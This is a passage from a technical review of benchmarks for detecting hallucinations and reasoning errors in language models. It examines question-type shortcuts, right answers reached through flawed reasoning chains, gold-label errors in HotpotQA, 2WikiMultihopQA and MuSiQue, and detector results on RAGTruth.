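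One study tested a probe of Llama-3-8B's activations on HotpotQA, then repeated the test without questions that had only two possible answers. It also reports results for a simpler detector, which prompted the model to answer in one word and measured its confidence by the probabilities of its most likely first tokens.

| AUROC on HotpotQA | All questions | Without two-way questions |
|---|---|---|
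| Probe on activations | 0.806 | 0.732 |
| Question only | 0.684 | 0.554 |
| Difference | 0.122 | 0.178 |
| Confidence in a one-word answer | 0.777 | 0.738 |

Measured as points above chance on the full set, the probe scores 0.306 and the question-only classifier scores 0.184. The classifier therefore achieves 60% of the probe's advantage over chance without using the model's activations. Removing the two-way questions lowers that share to 23%.

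The value of 0.684 may be a copying error. It matches the score that Seo and colleagues give for HaluEval in another table, which lists 0.701 for HotpotQA. Using 0.701 would reduce the difference on the full set from 0.122 to 0.104 and slightly strengthen the sceptics' case.

The subtraction can also understate what the probe learned about the model. If a model knows little about films and its activations reflect this, both the question and the activations would predict an error on a film question, but the subtraction attributes this shared signal entirely to the question. AUROC scores are also not generally additive, so the difference is only a rough guide.

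Even so, the results support a limited version of the sceptical view. The probe scores lower without the two-way questions, but still much higher than the question-only classifier. The confidence measure's score falls by less and ends up slightly above the probe's. This measure has only a couple of adjustable settings, so it can learn little about which topics or types of question produce errors.

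Subject area can matter more than form. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the question-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.826 and the probe 0.888. When Seo and colleagues rearranged the data so that training and test questions came from different subject areas, the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703.

In these experiments, models answered from memory. When the prompt includes passages, errors should depend less on a model's knowledge of the subject, but the form of the question still matters. Miftakhova and Zaytsev supplied HotpotQA's passages, but their prompt-length baseline could not measure how much of their early probes' performance came from the difference between questions with two possible answers and open questions.

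### Question type in 2WikiMultihopQA

2WikiMultihopQA is particularly vulnerable to this shortcut. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up 51% of the dataset, and most have only two possible answers, such as yes and no or the names of two films. Their wording is also easy to recognise, because Ho and colleagues generated the questions from templates. A classifier could learn to identify "Who was born first" without learning anything about the reasoning that follows.

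As a hypothetical example, suppose a model correctly answers 90% of two-way questions and 60% of open questions, and a test set contains 100 of each. The model makes 10 errors on the two-way questions and 40 on the open ones, so it gives 50 wrong answers and 150 correct ones. A detector that uses only the question type gives the open questions a higher risk score.

To find its AUROC, pick one wrong and one correct answer at random:

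1. The wrong answer is to an open question and the correct one is to a two-way question with probability 40/50 × 90/150 = 0.48. The detector ranks these pairs correctly.
2. Both answers are to questions of the same type with probability 40/50 × 60/150 + 10/50 × 90/150 = 0.44. The detector gives them equal scores, and a tie counts as half.
3. The AUROC is therefore 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

This score is as high as those of some published detectors, even though this detector does not use the answers. Among questions of the same type, it cannot score above 0.5.

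Real accuracies give a similar figure. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* reports GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on each of the four question types. With those accuracies, ranking questions by type alone would give an AUROC of about 0.66 if the types were as common as they are in the full dataset.

The simplest remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for each question type. Removing the two-way questions, as Seo and colleagues did for HotpotQA, would discard half of 2WikiMultihopQA and still leave the difference between compositional and inference questions.

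### Tests that block these shortcuts

Error injection can rule out shortcuts in the questions, but the correct and false answers may differ in style. Sampled errors tend to have the opposite weakness. Their answers all come from the same model, so the style is more uniform, but the shortcuts in the questions remain.

A test can use sampled errors and still prevent a detector from scoring well from the questions alone. ReTruthQA's main test pairs a hallucinated response with a sound one for each question, so a detector that saw only the questions would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Question type therefore cannot explain the score of Sun and colleagues' detector, which also clearly outperformed response length as a predictor of hallucination.

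Researchers can also keep a dataset's questions and discard its injected answers. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) had several models write new answers to HaluEval's questions. They labelled an answer as hallucinated if it disagreed with the reference, and counted "I don't know" as truthful. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.71 on answers from two small Llama models.

This avoids the difference in style between ChatGPT's sentences and HotpotQA's short gold answers, but not the effect of question type. Semantic entropy cannot exceed 0.69 when a model has only two answers to choose from, but it reaches 2.30 with ten different answers to an open question. The method can therefore rank open questions as riskier without learning from labels. Seo and colleagues' question-only classifier scored 0.684 when predicting Llama-3-8B's errors on HaluEval's questions. The two studies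 used different models and procedures, but the scores are close enough to make a question-only baseline worth adding.

The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses the same procedure to generate, label and score answers for detectors based on repeated samples, token probabilities or activations. This prevents a detector from looking better merely because its developers prepared the data differently. It does not remove shortcuts in the questions themselves, which every detector could still use.

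## Whether a right answer shows right reasoning

Researchers who collect a model's own mistakes usually label each response by whether its final answer is right. These labels are correct for training a detector of wrong answers, but a detector of reasoning errors must be trained on labels that show whether the reasoning was sound. The final answer shows this only if right answers come from sound reasoning and wrong ones from flawed reasoning. Doubts about whether right answers show sound reasoning go back to 2019, when two groups tested whether HotpotQA's questions needed more than one hop.

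### HotpotQA questions with one-hop answers

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not link passages. It used BERT, an early language model, to read each of a question's ten passages separately. For each passage, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the passage was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the passage with the lowest score. Its F1 was 67.1, less than three points below the best system in their comparison.

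One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from the passage on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then from the passage on the bonobo that it was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten passages describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without using the passage on the reserve.

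People could take such shortcuts too. Graduate students who saw only one of the two gold passages, along with the distractors, had an F1 of 82.1 on 200 bridge questions (those with a bridge entity). Others who saw all ten passages scored 87.4. Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why:

- 27 needed more than one hop.
- 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example.
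- 26 included conditions that a reader could ignore. One described a company's founder in detail, although the company had only one founder.
- 8 were really single-hop questions.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous gold answers.

Stronger distractors helped less than one might expect. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that fooled the model, its F1 fell to 46.8, but retraining on similar distractors raised it back to 60.1.

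Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their model to one sentence at a time. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence that gives the answer, Delhi, also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. The 57.2% figure probably overestimates how many questions the model could answer, because some sentences contain several plausible answers.

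Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue's filter to address this problem, and they found their dataset harder to answer through shortcuts than HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA. But when they reapplied the filter to the finished validation questions, 21% of the final hops failed it, so some shortcuts remain.

### Right answers from systems that miss the parts

A question may have a shortcut that a given system does not use. To test whether systems could supply the intermediate facts, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions, which they checked by hand. They then gave three leading systems both the original questions and the sub-questions.

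In one example, a system is asked in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. It correctly answers 1999, but when asked which film this was, it names *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

The table shows how often a system missed at least one sub-question after answering the whole question correctly. The lenient measure accepts answers that mostly overlap with the gold answer, and its percentages can be calculated from the counts that Tang and colleagues report.

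| System | Exact match | Lenient match |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4% | 48.9% |
| DecompRC | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| CogQA | 49.8% | 38.9% |

Tang and colleagues emphasise the exact-match figures, but the lenient figures are more informative because exact matching counts a film title without the word "(film)" as a miss. The most common pattern was to miss the first sub-question and get the second right, as one would expect from a system that matches words near the answer and skips the bridge entity.

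The test is indirect, however, because a system trained on long questions might identify the right film while answering the whole question but get a short question about it wrong. Some wrong answers to short questions may therefore not reflect faulty reasoning on the original question.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, ran a similar test on models that write their answers instead of copying them from a passage. They mostly used another dataset, ComplexWebQuestions. A model given relevant passages answered 88% of the whole questions correctly when it got both parts right, and 75% when it got only the second part right. For a model answering from memory, the figures were 85% and 46%. Getting the first part right made much less difference when the model had passages, so a right final answer was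 weaker evidence that it had got the first part right.

### The easy four fifths of 2WikiMultihopQA

Ho and colleagues knew about the 2019 findings and designed 2WikiMultihopQA to require several hops. To check that it did, they used a single-hop BERT model like that of Min and colleagues, and they report two results that seem to conflict.

Ho and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which the model trains on four fifths of the data and answers the remaining fifth, until it has answered every question. Its average F1 was 86.7. The 154,878 questions it solved, 80% of the dataset, became a training subset called train-medium. They divided the other 37,728 equally among a train-hard subset, the development set and the test set.

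In the second result, the single-hop model's F1 was 55.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. Ho and colleagues conclude from this gap that many 2WikiMultihopQA questions require multi-hop reasoning. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the dataset "ensures that multi-hop reasoning is required".

Both figures can be right if the second test used only the hard questions. Ho and colleagues do not say which split they used, but their multi-hop baseline scored 41.0 in the same experiments. An extended version of that baseline scored 42.5 on the development set and 43.9 on the test set, which suggests the data were similar.

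A model could score 55.9 on questions it had already failed partly because failed answers can still earn partial credit for words they share with the correct answer. Even if every solved question scored 100, the failed ones must have averaged about 32 for the overall F1 to reach 86.7. Lucky guesses also vary between training runs, so a model that guesses on questions with two possible answers will get about half of its earlier misses right the second time.

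The lower score therefore describes at most the hardest fifth of the dataset, and it is weak evidence even there. The single-hop model beat the multi-hop baseline by 15 points even though it could not combine passages, probably because BERT was better at reading comprehension. A lower score than on HotpotQA shows that the questions were harder for this model, but it does not show that the extra hops made them harder.

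However, a question "solved by a single-hop model" may still need more than one fact. To average 86.7, the model needed an F1 of about 74 on comparison and bridge-comparison questions, which are half the dataset, even if it scored perfectly on the rest. Min and colleagues' model scored only 54, close to chance, on HotpotQA comparison questions that needed two facts. The model tested on 2WikiMultihopQA may have learned that someone born in 1650 was usually born before the other person in the question, or remembered people and films that appeared in several parts of the data. It must have guessed the answers to other questions. A sound answer to a comparison or bridge-comparison question still needs two or more facts, but a right answer is poor evidence that a model used them.

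Train-medium supplies 92% of 2WikiMultihopQA's training questions, and a model can answer these correctly without linking the passages. A researcher who samples training questions at random and labels responses by their answers will therefore mostly be using such questions. A modern language model may still work through every hop, especially if it has not trained on these templates, but the researcher can't tell from its answer whether it did.

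Using only train-hard reduces the risk and still leaves 12,576 questions. However, faulty questions are probably more common in that subset, because a solver also fails when the gold answer is wrong.

Error injection is less exposed to this problem because it starts from a sound chain of reasoning. But a detector can still catch an injected error without following the chain. If the question asks for an animal and only one passage describes one, the detector can reject any injected answer that isn't an animal.

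### Flawed chains from language models

Current models usually write out their reasoning, so researchers can inspect it directly. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) asked models to give evidence triples with each answer. They count an answer as spuriously correct if it is right but at least one triple is factually wrong. In one example, the question is whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The model dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980, while the gold triple gives 1951, but its answer, Kurosawa, is still correct because both years are earlier than Tarantino's first award.

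In 2024, the same researchers had found spurious correctness in 31% of cases on JEMHopQA, a Japanese multi-hop dataset with evidence triples. The 31% is out of all cases, including those with wrong answers, so the share among right answers must have been higher.

The 2025 study also tested whether a model's confidence could reveal these cases. Ishii and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question, scored each triple by how many of the responses contained it, and gave the whole chain the score of its lowest-scoring triple. On JEMHopQA, this score detected spurious correctness with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.84 across three models, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence in the answer alone. On 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, the AUROC was 0.10 to 0.26 higher with triple-level confidence. A model can evidently give a consistent answer while varying the supporting facts, so a detector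 that uses only the answer misses much of the available signal.

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, classified the errors in more detail. They gave 240 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Annotators labelled all 1,440 responses, and the analysis covered the 1,080 left after excluding questions whose passages lacked the answer.

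The annotators' final scheme has seven categories, based mainly on how the model's hops compare with the required ones. Yadav and colleagues count a hop each time the model draws on a new document. The first scheme had four loose labels, such as "overthinking" and "faulty", and the annotators often disagreed about which applied. The second had ten categories, some of which overlapped. The last column below uses the stricter test of whether the chain contains an invalid or unsupported step.

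| Category | Reasoning error? |
|---|---|
| Required number of hops, all correct | No |
| Required number of hops, some incorrect | Yes |
| Too few hops, all correct | Yes, if the conclusion needs the missing hop |
| Too few hops, some incorrect | Yes |
| Irrelevant hops after the required ones | Not necessarily |
| Irrelevant hops before or between the required ones | Sometimes |
| Misread question | Yes |

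Yadav and colleagues plot chain quality against accuracy for each model but give no overall rate of right answers with flawed chains. On 2WikiMultihopQA, most models had fully correct chains about 80% of the time and nearly perfect answers, which implies that almost a fifth of the right answers came with flawed chains. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that right answers come "almost exclusively" from fully correct chains.

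The gap between accuracy and fully correct reasoning was wider on MuSiQue, where the larger models had relatively high accuracy but produced fully correct chains only 45–65% of the time. It was widest for DeepSeek-R1. The gap overstates how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning, because a chain that reaches the answer and then checks an irrelevant passage also doesn't count as fully correct.

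*PRO-Step* (2026) describes a method for training models that retrieve passages as they reason. Even after this training, 26.8% of the model's 474 correct responses contained at least one flawed intermediate step. The method learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. When only the final answer determined which was better, 19.8% of the preferred responses had a right answer but a flawed reasoning chain. Scoring the individual steps reduced this to 10.7%.

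These studies define flawed reasoning differently, so the rates they report are not directly comparable. But none of them supports treating a right answer as proof of sound reasoning.

### What answer labels do to a detector

Suppose a model writes 100 reasoning chains, and 80 of their answers are marked right. Of those 80 chains, 15 are flawed. Of the 20 chains whose answers are marked wrong, 18 are flawed. The other two might be sound chains whose answers were copied incorrectly or checked against a bad gold answer.

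| | Flawed chain | Sound chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right answer | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

If a researcher labels a chain as flawed whenever its answer is wrong, 18 of the 20 "flawed" labels are correct, a precision of 0.90. But they cover only 18 of the 33 flawed chains, a recall of 0.55. The other 15 enter the training set labelled as sound, and make up 19% of the chains with that label.

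The same labels also distort testing. A perfect detector of flawed reasoning would flag all 33 flawed chains, but 15 of these would count as false alarms under the answer labels, giving it a measured precision of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that flagged exactly the 20 wrong answers would have an AUROC of 1, even though it would miss nearly half of the flawed chains.

A wrong answer is therefore fairly good evidence that the reasoning chain is flawed, but a right answer is much weaker evidence that it is sound. This imbalance should be greatest on questions with two possible answers, where guesses are often right. It may also grow as models improve, because if training removes wrong answers faster than flawed steps, a larger share of the remaining flaws will be in chains that end in right answers.

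### What step-level labels require

An alternative is to label the reasoning steps. In SAFE, for example, a fallacy counts as an error even if the answer is right. Such labels, if accurate, would identify all 33 flawed chains in the example above, but producing them requires more than a gold answer.

To label a model's reasoning, the dataset has to record the intermediate facts, and the reasoning has to divide into units that a labeller can match to them. Ishii and colleagues could automate their labelling because they made the models write triples and used datasets with gold triples. Free-form reasoning is harder to match, and valid reasoning that takes a different route may not match at all.

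The labels have to cover inferences as well as facts, because a reasoning chain can contain only correct triples, and so pass a check of the triples alone, but still end in a fallacy. An example is the argument that the 5th Earl of Exeter must be the 7th Earl's grandfather because they share a name.

Third, checking reasoning steps takes many hours of human work. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a set of four-hop questions with a verified answer for every hop. Ten trained students spent about 300 hours reviewing 1,172 candidate questions, roughly 15 minutes each, and 967 were kept. This produced gold steps but no labels for any model's reasoning chains. Yadav and colleagues put annotation time at about four minutes per MuSiQue response, so 10,000 responses would take about 667 hours.

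Yadav and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. It first listed the hops in a response and then chose a category, and it was about 20 times faster than the annotators. It agreed with them on 74–93% of cases from 2WikiMultihopQA, 65–76% from HotpotQA and 47–78% from MuSiQue, depending on which model had written the response. The judge was least reliable on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. Agreement on whether a chain was flawed at all was probably higher, since some disagreements must have been between two kinds of flaw.

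Asking a model the sub-questions separately does not replace labelling its reasoning chain, because a model can answer each one correctly and still fail to combine the answers properly. Gu and colleagues found that models answering without written reasoning got only about 60% of the four-hop questions right even when they had answered all four parts correctly.

Even accurate step labels describe only the reasoning a model wrote down. Yadav and colleagues cite research suggesting that written chains are often rationalisations of an answer the model reached in some other way. This matters less for a verifier, which judges whether the text supports the conclusion. To find out whether the model relied on the passages, researchers have to change the evidence, for example by replacing real people with invented ones, and see whether the answer changes.

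## How accurate the benchmark labels are

Labels for answers and for reasoning steps both depend on what the dataset records as correct. If that record is wrong, a detector can learn to flag sound reasoning or accept unsupported claims, and testing can count its correct judgements as mistakes. Some errors date from when the datasets were built. Others appear later, when facts change or when a researcher compares a model's answer with the gold answer.

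### Facts missing from the passages

The program behind 2WikiMultihopQA took its facts from Wikidata and checked that the Wikipedia passages mentioned the right names. The supporting fact was the first sentence in the subject's passage that named the object of the triple. This works for (Lord William Beauclerk, mother, Lady Diana de Vere), because the first sentence that names Lady Diana describes Lord William as the son of Charles Beauclerk and "his wife Lady Diana de Vere".

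The first sentence that names the object of a triple does not always support the triple. Ho and colleagues give the example (Rakel Dink, spouse, Hrant Dink), where the first sentence to name Hrant Dink describes Rakel Dink as an activist and "head of the Hrant Dink Foundation". The triple is true, but a reader could not infer a marriage from this sentence. A verifier trained to accept the sentence as evidence would learn that a passage supports a relation whenever the passage mentions the right name.

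Ho and colleagues noticed that such mismatches were common when the subject and object had similar names, so they checked those cases by hand. They then read 100 random training questions and found that eight still had a mismatch. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, or about 7,000 to 25,000 of the 167,454 training questions.

Some relations are more reliable than others. Wikipedia and Wikidata usually give the same date of birth for a person, but often list different occupations. For example, Wikipedia describes Ebenezer Adam as an educationist and politician, while Wikidata lists only "politician". A question asking whether he shared an occupation with another educationist could therefore have the wrong gold answer. Ho and colleagues checked the occupation questions by hand for this reason.

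### Other names, other answers and old facts

Even a true gold answer can be a poor standard for grading. The original 2WikiMultihopQA records one name for each person or thing, so a correct answer that uses another name may not match. A later release adds Wikidata identifiers and aliases for all compositional and inference questions, but only for those comparison and bridge-comparison questions that ask about countries.

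A question may also have several valid answers. Someone with three children may have many grandchildren, so Ho and colleagues built inference questions only from relations with a single value in Wikidata. This does not help if Wikidata lists only one of the three children. For compositional questions, the check they describe covers only the first hop. It would exclude a film with two directors but not a director with two awards, and a model that named the award missing from the benchmark's answer would be marked wrong. If such gaps are common in one subject, a detector could also learn to predict errors from the subject alone.

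HotpotQA has a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several language models questions from fifteen benchmarks, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found problems with up to 30% of the questions in the reading-comprehension benchmarks, which included 250 questions from HotpotQA. Most of the problematic questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every valid answer.

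A question can also have more than one valid reasoning chain. *ConRAG* converts multi-hop questions into questions about how two entities are related. On 1,000 questions converted from 2WikiMultihopQA, its system reproduced none of the recorded links in 357 cases, but 58 of those responses contained a different chain that the retrieved documents supported. The original questions probably allow fewer alternatives, because they specify the relations to follow.

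Finally, gold answers can become outdated. Ho and colleagues used copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from around the start of 2020, and some of their questions are about spouses, employers and awards, which can change. If a model receives the original passages, the gold answer still matches what they support. But if it answers from memory or searches the live web, a correct current answer may be labeled a hallucination.

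*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on five other benchmarks, using only questions whose answers can change. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the gold answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the benchmark. For 17% to 24% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the benchmark marked wrong. The search system that supplied the current answers was about 90% accurate, so some gold answers counted as out of date may still be correct. The share of all questions affected in 2WikiMultihopQA should be much lower, since many are about parents or dates of birth, which don't change.

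### SAFE's audit

Before training the SAFE verifier, Kwon and colleagues dropped every question for which gpt-oss-120b could not link triples from the gold passages into a path to the gold answer. The model had up to two extra rounds to find triples it had missed. The researchers ran the same audit on the validation questions, and they call questions that fail the audit "unverifiable".

| Dataset | Training questions unverifiable | Validation questions unverifiable |
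|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.63% | 3.09% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 4.45% | 7.16% |
| MuSiQue | 10.80% | 14.18% |

One unverifiable question asks where the composer of *The Private Lives of Elizabeth and Essex* died. The gold answer is Hollywood, but the passages give only the year of his death. A second question asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The passage describes her as Palestinian, but the gold answer is Lebanon. Kwon and colleagues call this answer wrong, though it may reflect her citizenship, which 2WikiMultihopQA takes from Wikidata.

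The audit was done by a language model, which makes mistakes. It rejected a question about the home city of a newspaper that sponsored a peace initiative, although the passages name both the sponsor and its city, Karachi. Kwon and colleagues give three such examples but do not estimate how common they are. A model that searches for a path can fail at any link, so some of MuSiQue's higher rate may come from its longer chains. Mo and colleagues' disputed count of extraction failures is another reason to be cautious when a model reports that a fact is missing.

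The higher rate among 2WikiMultihopQA's validation questions is unsurprising, since a single-hop solver failed all of them. They may also be harder for gpt-oss-120b to verify.

*ConRAG* also includes a simpler check that does not need a judge. It searches the gold passages for the words of each entity's name, and found at least one unsupported link in 95 of 6,785 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA (1.4%) and 312 of 2,066 from MuSiQue (15.1%). The 2WikiMultihopQA figure is too low as an estimate of all mismatches, because a mismatched question such as one about Rakel Dink's husband would pass. The MuSiQue figure is probably too high, because a language model had to identify the starting entity for some questions and sometimes chose the wrong one. If only missing bridge entities are counted, 186 MuSiQue questions (9%) fail. That is still far above the 2WikiMultihopQA rate, so both checks find more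 gaps in MuSiQue.

### Training on unverifiable questions

To test whether these gaps matter for training, Kwon and colleagues added 5,300 examples from unverifiable questions to the verifier's 11,515 training examples. The average accuracy of the five generators fell from 85.6% to 83.0%, with drops of 3.2 points on MuSiQue, 2.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.8 on HotpotQA.

Kwon and colleagues argue that the added examples taught the verifier to approve unsupported steps. This is plausible, because a chain that reaches "Hollywood" from passages without a place of death must contain an unsupported claim. The harm was limited, however. The generators averaged 76.7% without any verifier, so the verifier trained on the larger set kept about 70% of the benefit of the one trained without the added examples.

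The experiment does not show how much damage the datasets' natural share of faulty questions would do, because unverifiable examples made up almost a third of the larger training set but 3% to 11% of the original training questions. All the test questions had passed the same audit, which favours a verifier trained to the audit's standard. Adding 5,300 verified examples instead would have shown whether the drop came from faulty evidence or from some other effect of changing the training set.

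### Correct answers marked as hallucinations

A correct gold answer can still produce a wrong label if a program compares it badly with the model's answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this problem for ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers and calculates an F1 score from its length. Following earlier work, the study treats any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

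ROUGE-L can label a correct answer as a hallucination if it is much longer than the gold answer. For example, the gold answer to a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813", and a model replies with a 12-word sentence that correctly ends in "published in 1813". Only one word matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, which is scored as a hallucination. ROUGE-L can also label a wrong answer as correct. The answer "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the gold answer "24 episodes", which is high enough to count as correct.

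Long answers are affected most. When the gold answer is one word, any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3, even if it contains the gold word. Nearly a third of the gold answers in 2WikiMultihopQA are "yes" or "no", so this rule would penalise a model for answering those questions in full sentences.

*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE-L's labels with those of an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The answers come from two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three mostly single-hop datasets. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, ROUGE-L labeled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge labeled 39.0% correct.

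Three people also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed that an answer was a hallucination in 74% of the cases the judge had flagged, but in only 40% of those ROUGE-L had flagged. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary answers. The judge is clearly more accurate than ROUGE-L, but its labels are not reliable enough to treat as the truth.

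The choice of labels greatly changed some detectors' scores. The table gives AUROC on NQ-Open. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
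| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

For both models, counting words is the best of these three methods with ROUGE-L's labels, while semantic entropy is the best with the judge's labels. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as hallucinated, so a detector that flags long answers reproduces ROUGE-L's mistakes.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's answers, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. Comparing AUROC with chance (0.5) is more informative, and perplexity's advantage over chance falls by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084. On Llama's answers, perplexity's AUROC barely changes.

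### What wrong labels do to test scores

If 5% of the labels in a test set of 1,000 answers are wrong, a perfect detector's output will differ from those 50 labels, and its measured accuracy will be 95%. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong, a perfect detector's measured accuracy is 1 − e.

Small differences near this ceiling mean little. If one detector scores 94.5% and another 95.3%, they differ by eight answers, which the 50 wrong labels could easily account for. The second detector might be worse, because it can exceed 95% only by agreeing with some wrong labels.

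AUROC has a ceiling too. If half the answers are hallucinated and the flips are random, it is also 1 − e. It is lower when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are hallucinated and 5% of each group have the wrong label:

- The answers labelled as hallucinated include 95 real hallucinations and 45 sound answers.
- The answers labelled as sound include 855 sound answers and 5 hallucinations.

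A perfect detector's AUROC is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (95/140 − 5/860), or about 0.84, mainly because nearly a third of the answers labelled as hallucinated are not hallucinated, and the detector correctly gives them low scores.

Random label flips pull AUROC towards 0.5, as the example shows, which makes good detectors look worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) incorrectly states that label errors leave AUROC unbiased if they are independent of the detector's scores. The paper also states that a bias shared by the labels and the detector can distort the score. Such a bias can make poor detectors look better, which explains the inflated results with ROUGE-L.

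It would be a mistake to substitute SAFE's 7.16% for e and conclude that no detector can exceed 92.84% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Whether an unverifiable question produces a wrong label depends on the model's answer and on the meaning of hallucination. The question about the composer's place of death shows this, assuming that Hollywood is correct:

| Model's answer | Label from the gold answer | Is the label right if hallucination means false? | Is it right if hallucination means unsupported? |
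|---|---|---|---|
| "Hollywood" | Sound | Yes | No |
| "Vienna" | Hallucinated | Yes | Yes |
| "The passages give no place" | Hallucinated | No | No |

On the other hand, a question can pass the audit and still produce a wrong label if the grading program rejects a correct answer. To estimate e, researchers have to check a sample of the final labels, not just the questions.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, corrected the labels in a test set of 1,749 claims drawn from 14 benchmarks, including the multi-hop set HoVer. They judged 117 claims (6.7%) mislabelled and another 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. Before the corrections, the specialised detector MiniCheck ranked second of nine, with an F1 of 73.4 compared with 72.7 for OpenAI's o1. After they fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and fell to fifth, while o1 scored 85.4 and rose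 to second.

The new ranking may be biased in favour of general language models. Seo and colleagues inspected only claims where at least one of four such models gave a different label from the original, with reasoning that three LLM judges accepted. They left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models may label claims the same way. Wrong labels that matched the output of all four models stayed in the test set. Checking a random sample of the uninspected claims would show roughly how many there were.

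## Whether detectors work on other kinds of text

Shan and colleagues trained Osiris on short answers to MuSiQue questions, but they want companies to use it on the longer text that chatbots write. This assumes that multi-hop training teaches a detector to check whether a source supports a claim in general, not just to spot wrong answers to MuSiQue questions. One test is to run the detector on ordinary model output in which people have marked the hallucinations.

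### RAGTruth

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six language models 2,965 prompts and collected 17,790 responses, averaging 131 words. The prompts covered three tasks:

- answering an everyday question from three passages;
- describing a restaurant or bar from customer reviews and a list of its attributes in JSON, a data format;
- summarising a news article.

Two annotators marked the words in each response that contradicted the source or went beyond it. For example, one customer review praised a bar's happy hour, and a model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Such additions count as hallucinations even if they are true. The annotators agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination for 91.8% of responses. A third person reviewed large differences between their annotations.

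The test set has 150 prompts for each task and 2,700 responses in total. The other 15,090 responses are for training, as *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on another detector, confirms.

Across the whole collection, 43.1% of responses contain a hallucination. The rate is 68.6% for descriptions and about 30% for answers and summaries. Niu and colleagues give no overall rate for the test set, but it must be lower than 43.1%. If it were 43.1%, Osiris's published scores would mean that it flagged more responses than the test set contains.

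The results for other detectors imply that about 35% of the test-set responses contain a hallucination. GPT-4-turbo flagged every hallucinated description in the test set with a precision of 64.3%, so at most 64.3% of the descriptions contain a hallucination. Two detectors' recall on each task and overall implies that descriptions make up about 62% of the hallucinated responses. Since a third of all responses are descriptions, the overall hallucination rate is at most (0.643/3)/0.62, or about 35%. The test-set rates that Niu and colleagues give for four of the six models suggest a similar figure.

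### Osiris flags nearly everything

The table gives the scores that Shan and colleagues report on RAGTruth. The last two columns and the bottom row are based on an assumed base rate of 35%.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Responses flagged | Sound responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osiris | 0.938 | 0.366 | 0.527 | 90% | 87% |
| Same 7B model before training | 0.664 | 0.402 | 0.501 | 58% | 53% |
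| GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.446 | 0.548 | 56% | 47% |
| Flagging everything | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.519 | 100% | 100% |

Osiris flags about 2,420 of the 2,700 responses, or 90%. This share is its recall times the base rate of hallucination, divided by its precision (0.938 × 0.35 / 0.366). About 60 of the 280 responses it does not flag contain a hallucination.

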